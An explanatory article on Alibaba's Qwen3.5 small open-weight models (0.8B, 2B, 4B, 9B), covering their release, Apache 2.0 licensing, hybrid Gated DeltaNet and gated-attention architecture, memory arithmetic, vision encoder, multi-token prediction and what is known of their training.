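# Alibaba's Qwen3.5 small open-weight models (0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B), released in March 2026

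## What Alibaba released on March 2, 2026

Qwen is the name of both a series of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, and the team that builds them. On March 2, 2026, the team published four small models: Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each takes text, images and video as input and produces text. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, where most developers share open models, or from ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart for people who cannot reach Hugging Face. The release got more attention than small models usually do. In Alibaba's benchmark tables, the 9B scores higher than OpenAI's far larger gpt-oss-120B on many tests, and Elon Musk praised the models on X, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba's open-source lightweight Qwen models draw Musk's attention* (2026).

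### The family and its names

The four small models completed a family of eight, released in three batches over two weeks. The dates below come from the news list on Qwen's GitHub page.

| Date (2026) | Model | Type | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 16 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | mixture-of-experts | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| February 24 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | mixture-of-experts | 122 billion | 10 billion |
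| February 24 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | mixture-of-experts | 35 billion | 3 billion |
| February 24 | Qwen3.5-27B | dense | 27 billion | 27 billion |
| March 2 | Qwen3.5-9B | dense | 9 billion | 9 billion |
| March 2 | Qwen3.5-4B | dense | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| March 2 | Qwen3.5-2B | dense | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| March 2 | Qwen3.5-0.8B | dense | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion |

The number in a model's name gives its size in billions (B) of parameters, the values that a model learns in training and that determine its response to an input. A single figure, as in Qwen3.5-9B, indicates a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token (a unit of text, often a word or a piece of one). *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, confirms that all four small models are dense.

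Two parameter counts in a model's name indicate a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. In 397B-A17B, the first figure is the total and the A stands for "active", so the model uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for any one token.

The total parameter count determines how much memory a computer needs, because it has to keep all the experts ready. The active count roughly determines how much arithmetic each token requires. In *Qwen3.5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the flagship's download at 807 GB, about 42 times the size of Qwen's 19.3 GB folder for the 9B. But the flagship has less than twice as many active parameters as the 9B. The 35B-A3B uses fewer parameters per token than the 4B, but it needs a machine with room for all 35 billion. A small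 dense model therefore mainly saves memory, which phones and laptops are short of.

The model cards, the documentation pages that come with each model, can mislead on this point. Qwen's card for the 4B repeats a promotional paragraph about the whole family that mentions "sparse Mixture-of-Experts", but the specifications further down list no experts.

Besides the eight models, Alibaba sells access to two versions that run on its own servers. Qwen3.5-Plus is the 397B model with a longer context window, web search and a tool for running code, according to the Qwen researcher Junyang Lin, whom Willison quotes. Qwen3.5-Flash came out with the February 24 batch at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini*.

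### Terms on the model cards

Language models work on tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several; images and video frames become tokens too. The Qwen3.5 vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, up from 150,000 in Qwen3, the previous generation. A larger vocabulary can represent the same sentence in fewer tokens. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the announcement of the flagship, puts the gain at 10 to 60 percent in most languages, which matters for a family meant to cover 201 languages and dialects.

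All four small models have a context window of 262,144 tokens, very roughly 200,000 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both the question and the answer. Qwen says on the 4B model card that a rescaling technique called YaRN can extend the window to about a million tokens. It also advises users who run out of memory to shrink the window, but to keep at least 128,000 tokens to leave room for the model's reasoning.

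Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of data, which produces a base model. A base model asked "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with more quiz questions, because text containing that question often does. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason through problems, so it answers "Paris".

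Post-trained Qwen3.5 models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For example, when asked to type a phrase backwards, it might first spell the phrase out letter by letter. With thinking off, it answers directly. According to the 4B model card, Qwen3.5 models think by default, but the 0.8B and 2B answer directly unless the user changes a setting. Qwen3 users could also switch modes by typing a command into the conversation, which Qwen3.5 does not officially support.

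A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be compared on the same tasks. MMLU-Pro, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and the score is the percentage of right answers. The card on Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5-2B* page lists the 2B's score as 55.3 with thinking off and 66.5 with thinking on. Because of differences like this one, of about 11 points, a benchmark score is hard to interpret without the setting that produced it.

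### The downloads and their intended uses

Alibaba published two sets of weights (a model's parameters in file form) for each of the four sizes. The post-trained model has the plain name, such as Qwen3.5-9B, and the base model's name ends in "-Base".

The folder for the post-trained 9B model contains four weight files, which use about two bytes per parameter. It also contains a configuration file with the network's dimensions, the tokenizer (which turns text into tokens), a template for formatting conversations, settings for images and video, the model card and the license. The 2B folder has the same contents but only one weight file, and totals 4.57 GB. Users need a separate program to run the models. Several free programs support the family, including llama.cpp, which works on a wide range of hardware, and MLX, which is for Apple's chips.

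The base models are for developers. In its model cards, Qwen offers the 2B and 9B base models for research and fine-tuning (further training on one's own examples) and advises against interacting with them directly. Qwen did train the base models on the special markers that open and close a turn in a conversation. Developers can therefore fine-tune them for chat with LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to the model, without also retraining the large table that stores a representation of every token.

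It is not entirely clear whether the base models are only pretrained. Their cards describe them that way but also list post-training under "training stage". A developer who needed a clean starting point asked which description was right on Qwen's discussion page for the 9B base model, and the thread shows no reply. The "training stage" line is identical to the one on the post-trained models' cards, so a copying error seems the most likely explanation. The difference hardly matters for ordinary fine-tuning, but it matters to a researcher who wants to measure what post-training does to a model.

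According to VentureBeat, Alibaba intended the 0.8B and 2B models for prototyping and for devices where battery life matters. The 4B is a base for lightweight agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over several steps, using other software), and the 9B is a compact reasoning model. CnTechPost adds that the smallest model suits phones and connected devices that have to respond quickly.

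The Hugging Face model card for *Qwen3.5-0.8B* says that, "in light of its parameter scale", the model is intended for prototyping, fine-tuning for a specific task, and other research or development. The 2B card has the same sentence, but the 4B card does not. These uses are narrower than the talk of phones suggests, and they don't include using the 0.8B as a general assistant straight from the download. A developer could still fine-tune it for one narrow job, such as sorting incoming messages, and then put the result on a phone.

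CnTechPost also tied the release to Alibaba's hardware plans. On the same day, Alibaba opened pre-orders in China for its Qwen AI glasses, at a subsidized starting price of 1,997 yuan ($290). CnTechPost reports that Qwen models power the company's wearable devices, but does not say which models or whether they run on the glasses or on a server.

### What the Apache 2.0 license permits and requires

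The intended uses on the cards are advice, but the terms of the Apache License 2.0 are binding. Qwen (2026) applied this standard open-source software license to all its open-weight models in March. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models, commercially or not, without paying Alibaba. It also grants a license to any of the contributors' patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. It doesn't cap the number of users or ban competing with Alibaba. Companies use this freedom. The hosting company DeepInfra, for example, sells access to the 2B for $0.02 per million tokens read and $0.10 per million written, according to its *Qwen3.5-2B* page.

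Anyone who distributes copies must include the text of the license, mark the files they have changed, and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices. If the original comes with a file named NOTICE, they must also include its attributions (the 9B folder has no such file). Someone who only runs the model on a private computer has none of these duties. The license gives no right to use Alibaba's trademarks and provides no warranty, and anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent license.

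Section 4 of Apache 2.0 expressly lets people attach different terms to their modified versions if they meet the conditions above. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5 model may therefore have stricter terms than the original, so it is worth checking the license of the exact version one downloads. On Qwen's discussion page for the 2B base model, a user complained about Marlin-2B, a fine-tuned version that the company NemoStation released under the Business Source License. The user said that NemoStation's terms forbid competing products, and wrongly claimed that Apache 2.0 does not allow anyone to add such a restriction. The user also said that NemoStation left out the Apache text, which would be a breach if true.

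Alibaba cannot withdraw the permission it has given, because the copyright license is irrevocable. By August 2026 the GitHub page no longer included the sentence about all open-weight models and instead referred readers to the license file that comes with each model's weights. For the small Qwen3.5 models, that file is still the Apache 2.0 license.

### Open weights and open source

"Open-weight", the term Alibaba Cloud used when announcing the flagship, describes the models more exactly than "open source", the term most press reports used. Source code lets a programmer understand, change and rebuild a program. A file of nine billion numbers does not let them do the same with a model. The nearest equivalent to a model's source code is the code and data that produced those numbers.

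The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself.

Qwen3.5 satisfies this only in part. The parameters are public, and so is the code for running them, in free libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers. The folders for the 9B and 2B models contain no training code, and the GitHub page refers people who want to fine-tune the models to general-purpose tools such as Unsloth and Llama-Factory. Alibaba has described the training data only in general terms. In the flagship's announcement, it reports using many more visual and text tokens than for Qwen3, adding Chinese, English, multilingual,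 scientific and reasoning material, and filtering more strictly, but it names no sources and gives no proportions. The announcement links to one dataset that the company has released, HLE-Verified, but this is a corrected version of an exam for testing models, not training data.

In its February announcement, Alibaba mentioned an "upcoming technical report", the long paper in which a lab usually describes how it built a model. It had published one for Qwen3 in 2025. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a related model that also handles sound. However, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) still cites the launch blog post for the 9B, although it cites the full technical report for Qwen3.

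Outsiders can therefore run these models, inspect their internals and train them further, but they cannot recreate them. They also cannot search the training data for benchmark questions, which would be the most direct way to find out whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

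## What the published files show about how the models work

Alibaba's published files describe the finished network exactly, because programs need that description to run it. Qwen's configuration file for the 9B lists every layer by type and gives its dimensions. The model cards repeat most of these figures, and the documentation for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, explains how the parts connect. None of these sources explains why Alibaba chose this design. Two earlier research papers help explain the choice by reporting tests of the design's main components, Gated DeltaNet and gated attention, on other models.

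### From a token to a prediction

When the 9B receives the text "The capital of France is", the tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table called the embedding. Each row is a vector (a list of numbers) whose length, the model's hidden dimension, is 4,096 in the 9B. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer calculates a change to every vector and adds it, so the vector for "is" gradually accumulates information from the words before it.

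After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector for "is" and the vector for each entry in the vocabulary, multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. This gives 248,320 scores, which the model converts into probabilities. "Paris" should get the highest. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

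The table combines the configuration file with the cards for the 0.8B and 2B on Hugging Face and Qwen's card for the 4B.

| Model | Layers | Gated DeltaNet layers | Full-attention layers | Hidden dimension | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 | 18 | 6 | 1,024 | 248,320 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 18 | 6 | 2,048 | 248,320 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 24 | 8 | 2,560 | 248,320 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 24 | 8 | 4,096 | 248,320 |

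Both types of layer divide their work among heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different parameters. In the 4B and 9B, a full-attention layer has 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads of dimension 256, and a DeltaNet layer has 32 value heads and 16 query-key heads of dimension 128. The 0.8B has 8 query heads and 2 key-value heads in full attention, and 16 value heads and 16 query-key heads in DeltaNet. The 4B and 9B are equally deep and have identical heads, but the 9B is wider, which matters for memory.

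### The repeating block, and why these models are dense

Qwen's cards write the layout of the 4B and 9B as a formula:

8 × (3 × (Gated DeltaNet → FFN) → 1 × (Gated Attention → FFN))

Each model is built from groups of four layers, with three DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. The group appears eight times in the 4B and 9B models and six times in the 0.8B and 2B models.

The arrows show that each layer has two stages. In the first stage, DeltaNet or attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The prediction after "is" depends on "France", and only this stage can carry information from "France" to "is". In the second stage, a feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token's vector separately. In the 9B, it expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it back. Assuming the usual three weight matrices per layer, the feed-forward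 networks contain about 4.8 billion parameters, half of the model's total.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace this feed-forward network. A Korean-language review of the Qwen3.5 architecture quotes the layout of the 35B-A3B, which is the same as the small models' layout except that it has "MoE" in place of "FFN". The phrase "sparse Mixture-of-Experts" on the small models' cards therefore applies only to larger models in the family. The 9B's configuration file also gives one feed-forward size and no number of experts, and the Transformers documentation covers the mixture-of-experts models on a separate page. At least one larger model, the 27B, is not sparse either, since Qwen's card for it shows the FFN layout.

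### Full attention and its gate

In a full-attention layer, each head multiplies a token's vector by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information relevant to the current token, and each key represents the kind of information its token contains. The head takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every token so far and divides each result by 16, the square root of the head dimension. The softmax function then turns these results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. If "France" had a weight of 0.9 when the model processed "is", the output would consist mostly of the value for "France".

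The keys and values of past tokens don't change, so the program stores them in a KV cache instead of recalculating them. The cache gives exact access to every earlier token, but it grows with each token, and the program has to compare each new query with every stored key. Doubling the length of a text doubles the cache and roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. Qwen limits the growth by having each group of four query heads share one key-value head, which makes the cache a quarter of the size it would be with 16 separate key-value heads.

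Qwen3.5 also adds a gate to standard attention. The layer multiplies its output, entry by entry, by numbers between 0 and 1 that it calculates from the current token:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the output of attention, X is the layer's input for the current token, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so without a gate it has to output a weighted average even when nothing in the text is relevant. Ordinary models tend to put the surplus weight on the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call this an attention sink. A gate with values near 0 lets the head output almost nothing.

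Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work on the Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants of the idea in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Their main experiments used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. Adding the gate lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, from 6.026 to 5.761. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8.

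The gain seems to come at least partly from the gating itself, not just from the 201 million parameters the gate added. When Qiu and colleagues used the same number of parameters for extra query heads instead, perplexity fell only to 5.953 and the MMLU score dropped slightly. A much smaller gate, with one number per head and 1.6 million parameters in all, achieved most of the improvement.

The gain was smaller in the experiment closest to the small Qwen3.5 models, which used a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. The researchers narrowed the feed-forward networks so that both versions had the same number of parameters. With the gate, perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130 and MMLU rose from 59.1 to 59.6, a difference that could easily be noise. A more convincing benefit for dense models is stability. In a deeper 1.7B model with a high learning rate (the size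 of the adjustments during training), training broke down without the gate, while the gated version trained successfully and was better than the ungated version trained at a lower rate.

The gate also reduced the attention sink as intended, cutting the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent in the 15B model. Qiu and colleagues suspected that this would help with long texts, so they trained models with context windows of up to 32,000 tokens and then extended the window fourfold with YaRN, the rescaling technique that Qwen recommends for very long inputs. Before the extension, the models with and without the gate scored almost the same on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks. Afterward, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. The researchers have no rigorous explanation for the difference.

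This result is relevant to the 4B and 9B, whose cards recommend the same factor of four to get from 262,144 tokens to about a million. But with stretching, even the gated model lost 6.9 points at 32,000 tokens, a length it had handled without it. Leaving YaRN off is probably better for anyone who doesn't need the longer window.

### How a Gated DeltaNet layer remembers

Three quarters of the layers keep no list of past tokens. Each of their value heads has a memory of fixed size, a square table of 128 by 128 numbers, and updates it once per token. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, gave the rule:

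Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − bₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + bₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Sₜ is the memory after token number t, and Sₜ₋₁ is the memory before it.
- kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the current token's key, value and query, each a column of 128 numbers. The layer scales keys and queries to length 1.
- The raised T turns a column into a row, so vₜ kₜᵀ is a square table that contains every entry of the value times every entry of the key.
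- I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged.
- aₜ is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory survives.
- bₜ is the writing strength, also between 0 and 1.
- oₜ is what the layer reads out for the current token.

The layer calculates aₜ and bₜ from the current token, so how much it forgets or writes depends on the text.

The rule is easier to understand when rearranged as Sₜ = aₜ Sₜ₋₁ + bₜ (vₜ − aₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ. The layer first fades the whole memory by the factor aₜ. It then reads the faded memory's value for the new key, subtracts this from the new value, and writes the difference, scaled by bₜ. This difference is the "delta" in the name. If the faded memory already returns the new value, the difference is zero and the layer adds nothing.

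A memory that is a two-by-two table of numbers is enough to show the effect. Suppose it stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 2) under the key (0, 1). With these keys, the stored values are the columns of the table. Then a token arrives with the key (1, 0) again but the value (5, 4), as might happen if a text gives a meeting's date and later changes it.

With a = 1 and b = 1, the factor I − kkᵀ wipes the first column and leaves the second alone. The term vkᵀ then puts (5, 4) in the empty column. In the calculation below, a semicolon separates the rows of a table:

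```
old memory                  S        = [3 2; 1 2]
wipe the first column       S(I-kkT) = [0 2; 0 2]
write the new value         + vkT    = [5 2; 4 2]
```

Plain linear attention, the older method behind this one, has no wiping step. It adds vkᵀ to the old memory and gets [8 2; 5 2], so the key (1, 0) now returns (8, 5), the sum of the old and new values, which is neither date. Different settings of a and b give other results:

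| Rule | Key (1, 0) returns | Key (0, 1) returns |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new token | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Plain linear attention | (8, 5) | (2, 2) |
| Gated DeltaNet, a = 1, b = 1 | (5, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Gated DeltaNet, a = 1, b = 0.5 | (4, 2.5) | (2, 2) |
| Gated DeltaNet, a = 0.5, b = 1 | (5, 4) | (1, 1) |

When b is 0.5, the stored value moves halfway to the new one. When a is 0.5, the new value is stored in full and everything else in memory is halved. Setting a near 0 clears almost the whole memory, which is useful when the subject of the text changes.

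The replacement is clean only because the two keys are at right angles. A table with two columns has room for only two such keys, and any third key overlaps with at least one of them. Suppose the next token stores (10, 10) under the key (0.6, 0.8), with a and b both at 1. Reading the key (1, 0) now gives (8.24, 7.6) instead of (5, 4), even though the new value was stored under a different key. A head in Qwen3.5 has room for 128 keys at right angles, while a full context window has 262,144 tokens. Real keys overlap anyway, and the models have many heads, but a memory like this cannot recall everything exactly.

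### Tests of Gated DeltaNet

The new rule combines two older ones. DeltaNet corrects stored values but has no gate, while Mamba2 has a gate but adds new values to old ones. Yang and colleagues trained a model of each type with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Then they hid a fact in a longer text and asked for it. These are the percentages of correct answers with texts of about 4,000 tokens:

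| Hidden fact and surrounding text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key in repetitive filler | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| Number in essays | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in essays | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Repetitive filler contains little worth storing, so a gate can only do harm there, and DeltaNet, which has no gate, does best. Essays fill the memory with other material, which DeltaNet can't clear without a gate. The combined rule handles both, but it fails on most of the long identifiers, which take more memory to store, and its score on the number test drops to 29.6 at 8,000 tokens. The researchers trained the model on sequences of 4,000 tokens, but the unfamiliar length can't fully explain the drop, since the same model still finds 91.8 percent of pass keys at 8,000 tokens.

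The weakness also appears on real documents. Yang and colleagues tested models on six tasks that require finding information in a text of up to 2,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6 percent, slightly more than Mamba2, while an ordinary transformer, which has attention in every layer, averaged 37.0. Two hybrids that mixed DeltaNet layers with attention layers beat the transformer, averaging 39.0 and 40.1. On the task with the widest gap between Gated DeltaNet and the transformer, they scored 23.7 and 52.2, and adding attention layers to Gated DeltaNet raised its score to 52.0.

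This is the best published argument for Qwen's mixed design, although neither hybrid has Qwen's layout. The hybrids' attention layers covered only the most recent 2,000 tokens, but the test documents were no longer than that, so those layers could still reach every token, as Qwen's can. The experiments support mixing the two types of layer, but they don't show that three to one is the best ratio or that eight attention layers are enough for a 262,144-token context.

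The paper's speed results are for training, and it has no comparable measurement of how fast a finished model generates text. Updating a memory one token at a time would leave most of a graphics processor idle, so the researchers devised a way to handle tokens in chunks. The processor does the arithmetic within each chunk in parallel, then passes the memory on to the next chunk. On one Nvidia H100, Gated DeltaNet trained about as fast as DeltaNet and 2,000 to 3,000 tokens per second slower than Mamba2. With short sequences of about 2,000 tokens, the ordinary transformer was fastest, because programmers have optimized attention heavily.

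That speed depends partly on software. According to the Transformers documentation, the library needs two optional packages to run its fast DeltaNet code. Without them, it switches without warning to a slower version that uses more memory. A benchmark run without the packages could therefore make the design look worse than it is.

### The memory sum

The memory saved when generating text is easier to calculate than the gain in speed. In the 9B, a full-attention layer has 4 key-value heads, and for each token every head stores a key and a value of 256 numbers each. That makes 4 × 256 × 2 = 2,048 numbers, or 4 KiB at 16 bits each. The model's eight full-attention layers therefore need 32 KiB per token, or 8 GiB for 262,144 tokens. If all 32 layers used full attention, the cache would need 32 GiB (about 34 GB), well over the 19.3 GB that the whole 9B folder takes up.

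The DeltaNet layers need far less memory, and the amount doesn't depend on the length of the text. Each head has a table of 128 × 128 numbers, which takes 32 KiB at 16 bits per number. Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models* gives the same figure. With 32 heads, a layer needs 1 MiB, so the 24 layers need 24 MiB. The configuration file has a 32-bit setting that probably applies to these tables, in which case the total is 48 MiB.

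| Tokens in the text | KV cache of the 9B | If all 32 layers used full attention | DeltaNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 128 MiB | 512 MiB | 24 MiB |
| 32,768 | 1 GiB | 4 GiB | 24 MiB |
| 131,072 | 4 GiB | 16 GiB | 24 MiB |
| 262,144 | 8 GiB | 32 GiB | 24 MiB |

A full-attention layer reaches 1 MiB of memory at 256 tokens, so a DeltaNet layer uses more memory on texts shorter than that.

The 4B has the same number of layers and the same heads as the 9B, so switching from the 9B to the 4B reduces the memory needed for weights but not for the KV cache. The 0.8B needs 12 KiB of cache per token, or 3 GiB for a full context window, plus 9 MiB for its DeltaNet layers. Its weights take about 1.6 GB at 16 bits, so with a long enough text the cache takes more memory than the weights. Storing the numbers with fewer bits reduces all these memory requirements, which matters on phones and laptops.

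### Images and video

A separate network called the vision encoder turns images into vectors that the model's layers can process. According to the documentation, Qwen3.5 reuses the encoder design of Qwen3-VL, an earlier series of vision models. In the 9B model, the encoder has 27 layers and a width of 1,152. It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, processes them together and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the vector for a text token. The model's layers then process image and text tokens in the same way.

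One image token covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, unless the software resizes it first. For video, the encoder combines frames in pairs, so each pair uses as many tokens as one still image of the same size.

The encoder's layers contain about 0.4 billion parameters, roughly 4 percent of the 9B model. A model on Hugging Face derived from the 4B has a smaller encoder, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, and the 4B itself very likely has the same one. Users who only need text can start the serving program vLLM with an option that skips the encoder, which frees memory for the KV cache.

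Alibaba trained the models on text and images together from the start, an approach called early fusion. The configuration file shows that the model still has a separate image encoder, whose final step converts image vectors to the size that the language layers expect. *Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore*, a post on Hugging Face's blog, infers that the model "doesn't need a separate vision adapter", but early fusion describes only how the parts learned to work together.

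All tokens, including image tokens, need positions. The dot product of a query and a key doesn't depend on where the two tokens are, so without position information attention could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Qwen3.5 uses rotary position embedding, which takes 64 of the 256 numbers in each query and key and groups them into 32 pairs. It treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query and key both move 100 places later, matching pairs rotate by the same extra angle and the dot product stays the same, so position affects it only through the distance between the tokens. The pairs rotate at different speeds, with faster ones distinguishing neighboring tokens and slower ones distinguishing distant tokens.

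A single running number works for text, but in an image 32 tokens wide it puts a token 32 places away from its neighbor directly below. Qwen3.5 gives visual tokens three positions instead, for time, height and width, and assigns 11, 11 and 10 of the pairs to them. It interleaves the three sets so that each gets both fast and slow pairs. For ordinary text, all three positions are the same number. The documentation warns developers who replace this component to keep the split, or the positions of image and video tokens will be wrong.

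The cards list rotary embedding only for the full-attention layers. DeltaNet layers process tokens in sequence, so the order of the text already affects their memory. They also blend each token's query, key and value with those of the three tokens before it, which helps with short phrases.

### Multi-token prediction

A language model normally has to run all its layers to produce one token. For a single user on a laptop, much of the time goes into moving billions of parameters from memory to the processor, and the arithmetic is comparatively quick. Checking several tokens in one run therefore takes little more time than producing one.

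Multi-token prediction makes use of this. Besides its 32 main layers, the 9B has one small extra layer that Alibaba trained to predict further ahead. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France". The main model produces "is", and the extra layer quickly drafts "Paris" and a full stop. The main model then processes both drafted tokens in one run, and the program compares them with the main model's own predictions. If they match, the user gets both, plus the next token, which the same run has also produced. If the main model's prediction is "the" instead of "Paris", the program uses "the" and discards both drafted tokens. Because the program keeps only tokens that match the main model's predictions, drafting changes the speed but not the answer, provided it is implemented correctly.

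Users have to turn the feature on. In its model cards, Qwen suggests drafting two tokens at a time in vLLM and running three drafting steps in SGLang, a similar program. The time saved depends on how often the drafted tokens are right, which is likely to be more often for boilerplate code than for a poem.

DeltaNet makes it harder to undo a drafted token that the main model rejects. A program can delete the token's entry from the KV cache, but the update to the DeltaNet memory has already mixed the token with everything else stored there. The program therefore has to keep an earlier copy of that memory and go back to it.

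### How much of each model is vocabulary

The embedding table has one row for each of the 248,320 vocabulary entries, and each row is as long as the hidden dimension. In the 9B, the table used for the lookup at the start has about 1.02 billion parameters. The comparison at the end needs a table of the same size. The 0.8B and 4B use one table for both, while the 9B has two separate tables with 2.03 billion parameters in total.

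The shares below are one table's parameters as a fraction of each model's total. The total is the size of the model's published folder divided by two bytes per parameter, except for the 0.8B, where it is the figure in the model's name.

| Model | Parameters in one vocabulary table | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 254 million | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 509 million | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 636 million | 14% |
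| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,017 million | 11% (21% for both tables) |

A large vocabulary takes up a much larger share of the smallest model. Expanding it from Qwen3's 150,000 entries adds about 100 million parameters to the 0.8B, an eighth of its size, which Alibaba could otherwise have used for more or wider layers. But the larger vocabulary can encode the same text in fewer tokens, which reduces processing time and cache use.

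The 9B is a dense model, but because it has a second table, it does not use all its parameters for every token. Looking up a token uses only one of the input table's 248,320 rows. The vision encoder is also unused when the input is only text, as is the extra prediction layer unless the user turns it on. Without these parts, the 9B uses about 8 billion parameters for each token of text.

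## Alibaba's account of how the models were trained

The published files do not record how Alibaba trained the models, so outsiders depend on a few short texts. The longest is Alibaba Cloud's February announcement of the flagship, which has several paragraphs on training. A press release from Alibaba (2026) adds a little, and the small models' cards have a short list of highlights written for the whole family. The newsletter The Batch, in *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, commented that Alibaba "shared little information" about how it built the models, and listed the training data and methods as undisclosed.

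The promised technical report had apparently not appeared nine months after the announcement. In August, Qwen was still asking researchers to cite the launch blog post for Qwen3.5. In November, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning, listed the report as "forthcoming". Alibaba has therefore given no official description of the training recipe for any of the four small models.

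### The pretraining data

Alibaba described the pretraining data mostly by comparison with Qwen3, as larger and more strictly filtered. It gave only rough figures for the data's size, none of them specific to a small model. The press release gives a figure of "trillions of vision-language tokens", and Alibaba Cloud says its training software ran stably up to "tens of trillions of tokens". The Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the successor model it describes needed roughly a third as many training tokens as the 397B flagship.

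Alibaba says Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 in Qwen3, but doesn't define "supports". The additions include Hawaiian and Fijian. On the 4B model card, Qwen averages its translation score over 55 languages and its score on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, over 29, so neither result covers most of the 201. The claim probably means that the training data included text in all these languages, which doesn't guarantee that the 0.8B model can write usable Fijian.

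### Early fusion and the older method

Developers built most earlier vision-language models by training a language model on text alone, then connecting it to a separately trained image encoder. They connected the two with an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take as input. They first trained only the adapter, on images paired with captions, then usually trained some or all of the language model as well, on a mixture of images and text.

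In early fusion, the model trains on images while it is still learning language. Suppose a training example contains a photo of a red bicycle followed by the words "a red bicycle against a wall". The encoder turns the photo into vectors, which go into the sequence before the words, and the model predicts each word from everything before it. From the text alone, "blue" would be about as likely as "red" after "a", so the model must use the photo to reduce its error. The resulting update changes the same language layers that are learning grammar and arithmetic from other examples.

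Early fusion is meant to let concepts learned from text and from images share parameters from the start. With the older method, the language layers are already trained on text before images are introduced, and later training on images can damage what they learned. The drawback of early fusion is that visual examples compete with text for a limited number of parameters, which should matter more in a 0.8B model than in a 397B one.

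On the 4B model card, Qwen credits early fusion for Qwen3.5 matching Qwen3 and outperforming Qwen3-VL. But Qwen3.5 also has a new layer design, more data and different post-training, so the comparison cannot show how much early fusion contributed. Measuring that would require training two models that are identical except that only one uses early fusion, and Alibaba has not published such an experiment.

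The report on Qwen3.5-Omni, the related model that also handles sound, gives some reason for doubt. Han and colleagues built it largely by the older method. They started with the Qwen3.5 language model, kept its parameters fixed, and trained the adapters for sound and images, then the encoders. They then trained all the parameters together on about 4 trillion tokens, nearly half of them audio. The larger Omni model scored 85.9 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 86.8 for its counterpart without sound, and did slightly better on one test of following instructions. Careful training can evidently add a new kind of input to a finished model with little loss of text skills.

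Alibaba also hasn't said how early in training the fusion began, what share of the tokens came from images, or whether the vision encoder started from scratch. Han and colleagues say they took their vision encoder from Qwen3.5, and they list its type as SigLIP2, a family of encoders that Google trained to match images with captions. If Alibaba started from one of these, the encoder had already learned a good deal before Alibaba connected it to the language model.

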